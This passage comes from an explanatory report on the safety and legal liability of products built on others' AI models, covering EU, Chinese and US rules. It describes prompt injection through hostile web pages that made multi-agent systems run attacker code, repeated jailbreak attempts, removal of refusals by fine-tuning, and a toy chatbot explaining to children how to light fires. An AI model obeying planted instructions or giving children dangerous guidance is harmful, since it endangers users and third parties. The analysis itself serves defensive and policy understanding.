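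Combining models in one product adds places where hostile instructions can take effect. One model may read web pages, another write code and a third decide which model works next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) planted hostile content on web pages that such systems would visit. With OpenAI's GPT-4o in every role, the systems ran the attackers' code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the software that coordinated the models. Attacks could succeed even when each model, tested alone, resisted hostile instructions or refused to do harm. A model may treat a request from another model in the same product as legitimate, even when the request came from a hostile web page.

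Integrators also add models as filters, but these have limits too. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* notes that Llama Guard, a model made to flag unsafe text, is less accurate on documents because it was trained mainly on answers. An integrator that uses Llama Guard to screen incoming letters would be giving it a task it was not mainly trained for.

A new model version can change a product even if the integrator does nothing. Providers usually let integrators choose between a dated version, which stays available until the provider retires it, and a general name that leads to the newest one. An integrator that uses the general name may get an upgrade overnight. If the product writes summaries for a hospital, the summaries may improve, but someone using a stolen password also gets a stronger model, and the integrator's test results describe a model the hospital no longer uses.

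Even a model version with a fixed date in its name can behave differently from one week to the next. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse, though the version names stayed the same. The faults concerned quality more than safety, but both matter to a customer such as a hospital. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one fault sent requests to servers configured for a different purpose. It affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud the share peaked at 0.18%, so a hospital using Claude there would have had much less to notice. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting.

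### How a plugin carries trust

A plugin needs permission to work in another product. When a hospital connects the summariser to its records system, an administrator approves the connection and the records system issues a token, a long string of characters that the integrator stores. The records system then accepts any request that includes the token, within the limits the administrator set. These requests need no password, and a thief's are hard to distinguish from the integrator's. The hospital is therefore in effect trusting everyone who can access the integrator's stored tokens.

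In August 2025, attackers exploited this kind of trust through Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many of Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support requests. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, the attackers had gained access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, as early as March. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for customers' connections.

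*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google accounts. The attack did not rely on a flaw in Salesforce's core software or on tricking the chatbot, so a safety test of Drift's language model, however good, would have missed the problem.

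TechCentral.ie's *Hackers steal data from Salesforce instances in widespread campaign* (2025) reported that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. One was Cloudflare, which provides security and network services to many websites. It searched the stolen support requests, found 104 tokens for its own services and replaced them. It saw no suspicious use of them. Cloudflare's customers had shared such details with Cloudflare, and many had probably never heard of Drift. The attackers had used a token stolen from one vendor to reach data held by a second, and that data contained tokens for the systems of a third.

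Several companies had to act to stop the theft. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Salesloft first said that customers without the Salesforce connection were safe, but by 28 August Larsen and colleagues were advising every Drift customer to treat all connected tokens as potentially stolen. Salesloft could replace the keys it managed centrally, but customers who had set up connections with their own keys had to identify those connections and cancel the keys themselves.

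The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved an AI tool, but its role is much less clear. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an engineer looking for a new job downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the attackers used the compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. The theft followed nine days later. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the AI tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed a model. The published accounts do not explain what the tool did, what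 permissions it had or whose model it ran on. The attackers may have misled the model, or they may simply have used access that the tool already had, as with Drift. Better refusals might help if the model was misled, but not if the attackers used existing access.

### Testing the product

An integrator can find many of these problems without seeing inside the model. It can run the finished summariser on thousands of invented notes and check that the summaries include every medicine and allergy. It can put hostile instructions in test letters, test long conversations as well as short ones, and try to open records that the tool's access token shouldn't allow. If it runs the same tests every day, it may also notice an unannounced change of model version.

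Rare failures are harder to find. If 3,000 realistic tests produce no failures, the integrator can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in a thousand (roughly three divided by the number of tests). At ten million requests a month, a rate of one in a thousand would still mean 10,000 failures a month. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is unlikely when somebody is trying to break the product. An attacker can keep trying until something works. In the US AI Safety Institute's tests, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average attack success rate from 57% to 80%.

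Other tests need the provider. If the summariser refuses to find a flaw in a bank's code, the integrator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or is refusing to use it. The difference matters because later fine-tuning might weaken the refusal but leave the skill intact. A provider can test a version without trained refusals, examine the model's internal workings and training data, and look for dangerous abilities before release. Williams and colleagues point out that an integrator with a model's weights may be better placed to find risks than one that fine-tunes through an API. They also doubt that providers can predict every change their customers will make, so a provider's tests can't replace the integrator's.

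Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* reports that participants in an April 2024 workshop on models with published weights gave model providers the main responsibility for safety and misuse evaluations, and gave companies that adapt models or build applications a secondary role. It suggests that providers fine-tune their own models toward bad behaviour before release to see how much harm a modified copy could do. This test gives a useful worst case for the model, but only the integrator knows which tools and records a product will have.

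Companies that build AI agents publish little about their safety testing. The first *AI Agent Index*, which Casper and colleagues published in early 2025, covered 67 agents. About 19% had a published safety policy, and fewer than 10% had any reported safety evaluation by outsiders. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents in more detail, most of them built on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It found no published results from internal safety testing for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23.

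Thirteen of those 30 agents could work with very little human involvement, but only four of the thirteen had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. All four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which make their own models. Other companies may test their agents but keep the results private, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. A hospital choosing between two summarisers would then have to ask each vendor for its results or test both products itself.

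## Legal duties of companies that build on a model

Most companies that build on someone else's model don't have to run safety tests or publish the results of any they do run. The European Union has gone furthest toward changing this. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and for AI systems, the finished products that people use. China and a few US states divide the duties differently.

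### Three roles in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses "provider" for both the company that develops a model and the company that sells a finished system under its own name. An integrator is therefore usually a system provider. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains the division of duties by four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Control explains most of the division, because the model provider chooses the training data and can test for dangerous abilities before release, while a hospital that deploys the system decides who uses it and whether anyone checks the result.

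Model providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give integrators information about the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Companies that publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

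These duties still apply when another company builds the model into its product. If a model provider has clearly excluded the EU market and an integrator sells a product containing the model there, the Commission treats the integrator as the model's provider, with all of a provider's duties.

An integrator's ordinary duties depend on what its product is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and controlling safety functions in products. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document it, design it for human oversight and show that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on sale. The hospital summariser may or may not be high-risk. If it only shortens notes, it may not count as a medical device that needs outside assessment, but it probably does if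 its maker sells it as a diagnostic aid.

Whether a system counts as high-risk therefore depends heavily on how its seller describes it. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under draft guidelines the Commission published on 19 May 2026, a system is high-risk if the company presents it as broadly useful and does not rule out high-risk uses. The maker of a general office assistant therefore has a strong reason to add a sentence ruling out those uses.

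Deployers of high-risk systems have the fewest duties. A hospital that deploys one, for example, must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it appears to present a risk.

### How a company becomes a provider under Article 25

Article 25 covers companies that take over someone else's AI system and change it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as EU legislators amended it in July 2026. Any one of three acts turns a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party into the provider of a high-risk system:

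1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can leave the provider's work with the original maker.
2. It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. This means a change that the maker did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed the system.
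3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital could do the third of these without any programming. Suppose it buys the summariser for discharge letters, then changes one line of the instructions so that the system ranks emergency patients by urgency, a use on the Act's high-risk list. The hospital is now the provider of a high-risk system. The second act is harder to judge. If the hospital fine-tunes a triage tool on its own patients and the maker's assessment allowed for local retraining, the hospital's legal duties stay the same. If the assessment did not, someone has to work out whether the retraining affected accuracy or another requirement, and the evidence on fine-tuning suggests that the hospital can't know without testing.

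All three acts involve a system that is already finished. An integrator that builds a recruitment tool directly on a bare model is a provider even without Article 25, because it develops the system and sells it under its own name.

Once a new provider takes over, the first one stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendments, made clear that this help includes technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, a warning about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The duty was much vaguer before then. It still has a large exception, because a first provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one owes no cooperation and need not hand over the documentation. Any first provider can also protect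 its trade secrets.

A single sentence in the summariser's terms can therefore help keep the product out of the high-risk class, and can also remove the maker's duty to help a hospital that ignores that sentence. The hospital would then have all of a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to carry them out. There is a fair argument for the exception, since a company that sold a letter-writing tool shouldn't have to support its use in an emergency ward. But the exception would be easier to defend if the maker also had to watch for the forbidden use, which Article 25 does not require.

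Under a separate rule, the manufacturer of a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device, counts as the provider of a high-risk AI system if the system is a safety component of the product and is sold under the manufacturer's name. It can be unclear whether AI is a safety component, as with FoloToy's talking bear, Kumma. The amended Act excludes AI that serves only for convenience or to assist the user, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. FoloToy could argue that conversation is entertainment. A regulator could answer that a bear that explains how to light a fire endangers a child whenever its filters fail. Even then, the AI would be high-risk only if the toy needed an outside safety assessment, and many toys don't.

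Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply. The July amendments added "AI model" to the list of parts, which makes it clear that a company like OpenAI or Anthropic has to sign such an agreement with the maker of a recruitment tool. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how the requirement will work when an integrator downloads a model's weights, since the supplier may never learn that the integrator exists. A small integrator that buys from a large model provider will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models, may publish recommended terms for component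 contracts, but using them is optional.

### The one-third test

A company that retrains a model, rather than building a system around it, may become a model provider under the EU AI Act, but the Act left the conditions unclear. A passage added in the final technical meetings limits a modifier's duties to the modification itself. *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the passage could extend those duties to anyone who alters a model. Bertuzzi doubted that the AI Office could monitor so many companies.

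The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sharply narrowed when a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

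A worked example shows how high this is. Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters, or weights, and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about three-quarters of a word long. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above 10²⁵, so the Act presumes systemic risk, and the threshold for a modifier is a third of it, 6 × 10²⁴. Now the summariser's maker fine-tunes the model on 50,000 discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, or 150 million tokens in all:

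6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10⁸) = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is one hundred-thousandth of the original compute, so the integrator would have to do 33,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold. The size of the model cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the test depends only on the amount of text. The integrator would need five trillion tokens, or five billion discharge letters.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The lower threshold can be much stricter than one based on the model's actual training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a modifier that knows the figure may use up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but one that doesn't may use only about 3.3 × 10²², about a ninetieth as much. A model provider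 that keeps its training compute secret could therefore increase its customers' legal risk.

A company whose changes to a model cross the threshold has to document only those changes and the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the modified one does too, and the company must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

The Commission chose this test because it expects a modification on that scale to change the model noticeably, and it doesn't think the original provider could foresee how the risk would change. It used a ratio so that the test would apply equally to large and small models, since retraining a large model takes more compute for the same amount of data. The Commission admits that few modifications may meet the test at present, and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

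The one-third test is a poor guide to safety, though, because the amount of compute a modifier used is only a weak indication of how the model now behaves. Medical fine-tuning made one version of Llama-3.1-8B far less safe, and training of that kind takes a tiny share of the original compute. Removing a model's refusals takes even less. An integrator that did so to a frontier model would probably stay below the threshold, while one that used far more compute to teach the model a harmless skill, such as Finnish grammar, might cross it.

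The Commission could still decide that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, because the compute threshold is only "indicative". Technology's Legal Edge expects the Commission to judge the degree of modification case by case. But the Commission's FAQ says that companies become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and that most fine-tuning is exempt. A company that had relied on this would have good reason to object if the Commission then fined it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision.

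*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to compute spent after training, for example on longer reasoning or on choosing among several answers. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing models among the ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold.

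*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by type instead. They count jailbreaking, training on human feedback and fine-tuning with large adjustments as substantial, and instructions, added documents and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. This would cover an integrator that removes a model's refusals, which is a clear improvement. But it would not cover the hidden instructions that turned five models into sources of health disinformation, and companies would argue at length about what "minor" means.

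Testing a model's behaviour before and after the change would measure the danger more directly. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes that companies state how often a fine-tuning method produces a model that misses set criteria, and estimates that a full audit would take minutes to hours of compute for methods like the one it studied. The auditor would also need the method and the training data, which companies may be less willing to provide than computer time. The compute test still has the advantage that a small company can apply it in an afternoon without a lawyer.

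Below the threshold, it isn't clear who is responsible for the changed model. A company that sells a lightly fine-tuned model under its own brand remains only a system provider, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act and the guidelines do not specify who must update the model's documentation, and infers that the original provider must still do so. But that provider did not make the change and may not know what it was. If nobody updates the documentation, a hospital using the changed model could receive a description of the original.

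The Commission warned that it might revise its approach as the technology develops. Its page for the guidelines is still dated 18 July 2025, although Mayer Brown gives dates in 2026. The July 2026 amendments concern the Act, not the guidelines. The Commission says it is also preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

### What applies now

EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so as of early December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

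| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans, including manipulative AI and social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers; duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI content by systems already on sale before August |
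| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers for models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

A high-risk system that is lawfully on sale before the new requirements apply to it can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives integrators a reason to launch early. It is not settled whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change, a question that will matter for nearly every embedded model. For example, a recruitment tool might go on sale in October 2027 and need a new model the following spring because the provider retires the original. If the replacement counts, most such tools will lose their exemption within a year or two; otherwise, a tool could run on a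 completely different model and still be exempt.

The AI Office can now demand information from model providers, test their models, require them to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, these went to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have their documents ready.

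The AI Office opened a channel through which integrators can report a model provider for failings in documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). However, an integrator that depends on one model may hesitate to report its supplier.

Integrators mostly answer to national authorities. The AI Office directly supervises an AI system when the same company or group of companies made both the system and its model, with some exceptions. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a hospital tool built on the same OpenAI model is supervised by the hospital's own country. National authorities are the least ready for this work. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 members had reportedly named their contact point for AI supervision to the Commission, although the deadline was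 August 2025.

### China's two tracks

Under Chinese measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The assessment covers training data and answers. It includes a refusal test, in which the national standard requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. Much of this concerns political content, so a high score is only limited evidence that a model will refuse to help a hacker.

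If an app calls an already filed model through an API, its maker goes through a lighter process, registering with the local branch of the regulator instead of filing nationally. The app must display its model's name and filing number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing and 105 apps or functions had registered locally. By 1 November 2025, filings had doubled to 611 and registrations had nearly tripled to 306.

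The number on the screen lets customers identify the model in a product, which EU law does not ensure they can do. FoloToy's customers had no way to check which model was in the bear, but in China a parent could look up the number in the regulator's published list. A dishonest company can still display the number of a model it doesn't use, but the regulator can then punish it for a simple false statement.

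The lighter route depends on the assumption that the filed model stays safe inside the app. This is reasonable if the model's refusals hold up under new instructions, but much less so if the app adds its own documents, tools and hidden instructions, any of which can weaken those refusals. The route is for apps that call a filed model directly, so a company that retrains the model will probably need its own filing. A tool that only a hospital's staff use may need neither the lighter route nor a filing, because the measures exclude organisations that don't offer the service to the public.

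### US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, it covers a similar range of companies and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

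Neither law is aimed at companies that build on a model. An integrator that only calls Claude or GPT through an API has not trained a model, so it has no duties as a frontier developer, regardless of how many people use its product or what the product lets them do. Fine-tuning is less clear. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training together with that used for later fine-tuning, so an integrator could arguably become a frontier developer by spending a few hours fine-tuning a model already above 10²⁶ operations. The same integrator would not meet the EU's one-third test. California probably did not intend SB 53 to cover such an integrator, and the law's heavier duties would in any case apply only if the integrator had very large revenues.

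Colorado based its rules on how AI is used, as the EU did with its high-risk list. Its 2024 law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care, so an integrator that sells a chatbot for a shoe shop is not covered. Developers must give deployers documentation about the tool, and deployers must tell people about its use, explain decisions that go against them and offer a human review. An integrator that sells a recruitment tool is a developer under this law, even if another company made the model inside.

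### Integrators outside these laws

An integrator that does not modify the model and avoids the high-risk fields has very few of these duties. The table shows how the laws apply to three products, each built on another company's model through an API.

| Product | EU AI Act | China, if open to the public | US state laws above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop chatbot | Tell people it is AI; mark generated content | Register; show the model's name and number | No duties |
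| Coding assistant that can find software flaws | The same | The same | No duties |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | High-risk duties from December 2027 | The same | Colorado: documentation for employers from January 2027 |

This seems about right for the shop chatbot. If it misquotes the refund policy, the customer can complain, and ordinary consumer law applies. Making every small shop or its software supplier run a full risk assessment would cost a lot and prevent little harm.

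A coding assistant may give thousands of strangers access to a frontier capability, yet in the EU its maker has the same few duties as the maker of a shop chatbot. The maker does not have to test whether its instructions have weakened the model's refusals, check who its customers are or tell the model provider about suspicious use. The lists of high-risk uses focus on people directly affected by a decision, such as job applicants or patients, and do not cover someone whose bank is hacked with the help of a coding tool. The model provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, including this one, but it does not run the product and sometimes cannot see its traffic.

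Narrower laws cover some products. The EU's new ban on sexual images applies to an integrator that sells an image editor built on someone else's model. If the editor can readily produce such images, the integrator needs reasonable safeguards against it, whatever the model provider has done. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that offer companion chatbots to follow a protocol for suicidal users and to protect minors, whichever model they use. Both rules followed public alarm about a particular kind of product, and neither would cover the coding assistant.

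## Who pays when an embedded model causes harm

An integrator with few duties under these laws may still have to pay if its product hurts someone. Product liability law lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product, often without showing that the maker was careless. Courts have long applied it to products with parts from several companies, such as a car with another firm's brakes. It is harder to apply to an AI model, because the same model may be used in a toy and on a bank's help desk, and its provider can keep changing it after the toy is sold.

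### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU member states must apply a new product liability law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), from 9 December 2026. It covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. However, an older product counts as new if a software update substantially modifies it, according to the preamble in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). A toymaker that replaces the AI model in an older toy bear might therefore bring it under the new law.

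Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't mention general-purpose models, but a model behind an API very probably counts as a component, because a model is software and a component can be intangible. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but an integrator that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

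Information does not count as a product. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper was not liable under the old directive for a health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours. A chatbot's harmful answer could be treated as information or as a malfunction of the software that produced it. Companies will certainly argue that it is information. The preamble supports treating it as a malfunction, since it makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a product designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

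The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss, privacy breaches or discrimination on their own, and only individuals can claim. A bank therefore cannot claim under the directive if a criminal uses an embedded coding assistant to break into its systems.

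If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim full compensation from either the product's manufacturer or the component's maker, provided that the manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. The component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions to the component maker. This defence will matter a lot for AI models, because the product's manufacturer chooses the model, the hidden instructions and the filters as part of the product's design.

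Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, and that cause was within their control. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, so a toy that depends on a cloud model stays within its control for as long as the toy works. An integrator that let its provider upgrade the model can't avoid liability by showing that the old version was safe. A company also can't reduce its liability by showing that a hacker exploited the flaw. However, an owner who carelessly ignores a safety update may receive less compensation.

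The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
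- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble adds that claimants need not explain how an AI system works.

The defendant can try to rebut each of these presumptions. Disclosure is also limited to evidence the defendant has. Under a no-retention agreement, the provider may have no copy of the conversation, so the family of a child hurt by a toy would depend on the toymaker's records.

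A directive needs national laws to put it into effect, and progress is uneven. In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) reports that the Bundestag scheduled its final vote for 8 October, and a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that week that the law had passed. In Austria, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. The Commission usually answers a missed deadline with a letter of formal notice that gives the government two months to reply. *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes this procedure for other directives. Until Austria passes its law, an injured Austrian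 generally can't rely on the directive against a company, and the courts would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the new rules as far as its wording allows.

### American rules for components and bulk goods

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and American courts have not settled whether software is a product. If it is, two doctrines developed for physical goods could protect a model provider.

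The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many state courts follow, set out the usual rule for components in 1998. A component supplier is liable if the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Selling a sound part or giving ordinary technical advice does not make the supplier responsible for what the buyer builds, because a company that makes valves, for example, can't be an expert on every machine that contains one.

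A federal judge in Florida applied this rule to an AI model in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with chatbots on the Character.AI app. The judge let her claim against Google as a component maker proceed because she had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court tested the allegation.

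The bulk supplier doctrine, which grew largely out of chemicals cases, lets a supplier leave safety warnings to the buyer if it is reasonable to rely on that buyer. In a leading case, *Hoffman v. Houghton Chemical Corp.* (2001), workers injured in an explosion at an ink factory argued that the companies that sold solvents to the factory should have warned them directly. The highest court in Massachusetts affirmed judgments for the suppliers. It reasoned that bulk goods have countless uses and that buyers store, mix and repackage them, so a label on the delivery would rarely reach the person using the solvent. The court also found that requiring suppliers to find and warn every buyer's workers would be a crushing burden. To decide whether a supplier's reliance was reasonable, a court has to consider how dangerous the product is, what the buyer knows and how likely the buyer is to pass the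 warning on.

California's Supreme Court was stricter in a 2016 asbestos case, *Webb v. Special Electric Co.* A supplier in California must show that it actually relied on the buyer to warn people and that this reliance was reasonable. It isn't enough that the buyer was a large company that knew about asbestos.

A model provider resembles a solvent supplier in some ways. Both sell one product for countless uses, and buyers combine it with other things before it reaches end users. But a model, unlike a solvent, can refuse a request, and a provider that runs the model itself can examine the traffic. The argument that suppliers can't reach the end user is therefore weaker for a model on the provider's own API than for a solvent, but about as strong for downloaded weights.

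### A harmful answer from a talking bear

Suppose a toy bear like Kumma, running on a general chatbot model, tells a five-year-old how to strike a match, and the child is badly burned.

In the EU, the toymaker would probably have to pay, even if it had tested the bear carefully. The court would consider how safe the public can expect a toy for small children to be and how children foreseeably behave. A warning on the box would not make the bear safe. The toymaker could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but this defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, and consumer groups have been publishing reports of such failures since 2025.

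The model provider has a better defence than the toymaker. Most adults who ask how to strike a match should get an answer, so the provider can argue that its model worked properly and that the toymaker chose the wrong model or failed to control it. This defence is convincing if the toymaker's instructions never mentioned children. If the toymaker told the model that it was talking to a five-year-old and it still explained how to strike a match, the model looks defective.

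An American court would give more weight to what each company knew and did. No court has decided this exact case, so the table shows likely results.

| What happened before the accident | EU directive | US doctrines |
|---|---|---|
| The toymaker hid that the product was for children | Toymaker pays; provider can blame the toy's design | Toymaker pays; provider sold a sound part |
| The toymaker disclosed it, and the provider warned that the model was unsuitable | Toymaker pays; provider's defence is still fairly good | Provider is protected if it reasonably trusted the toymaker to act on the warning |
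| The toymaker disclosed it, and the provider gave no warning | Toymaker pays; provider may be liable too | Provider is exposed, unless the toymaker already knew the danger |
| The provider's engineers helped to design the bear's behaviour | Both may be liable | Both may be liable, because the provider substantially participated |
| The provider's filters kept flagging the bear, and nobody acted | Both may be liable, since the use was foreseeable | Provider can hardly call its trust in the toymaker reasonable |

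The American approach has the unfortunate side effect of putting providers at a legal disadvantage if they ask at sign-up whether a product is for children. A family's lawyer can later use the answer against them, while a provider that asks only for a card number can claim it didn't know. Courts can correct for this by considering what the provider should have known, as they often do in negligence cases. Some toys on sale advertise the provider's model by name, which would make ignorance difficult to defend.

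### What Air Canada and Workday settle

Two well-known cases concern harms that the EU directive leaves out: a lost refund and job discrimination.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held Air Canada liable for misleading information from its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking, but staff later said that the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the information the chatbot gave. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions,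 and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada case is useful mainly because its reasoning is hard to dispute. A company that gives customers a chatbot is responsible for what the chatbot tells them. The case is a weak precedent because the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. The tribunal also did not decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI.

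*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier's liability. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that discrimination law covers employers and that it was only a software vendor.

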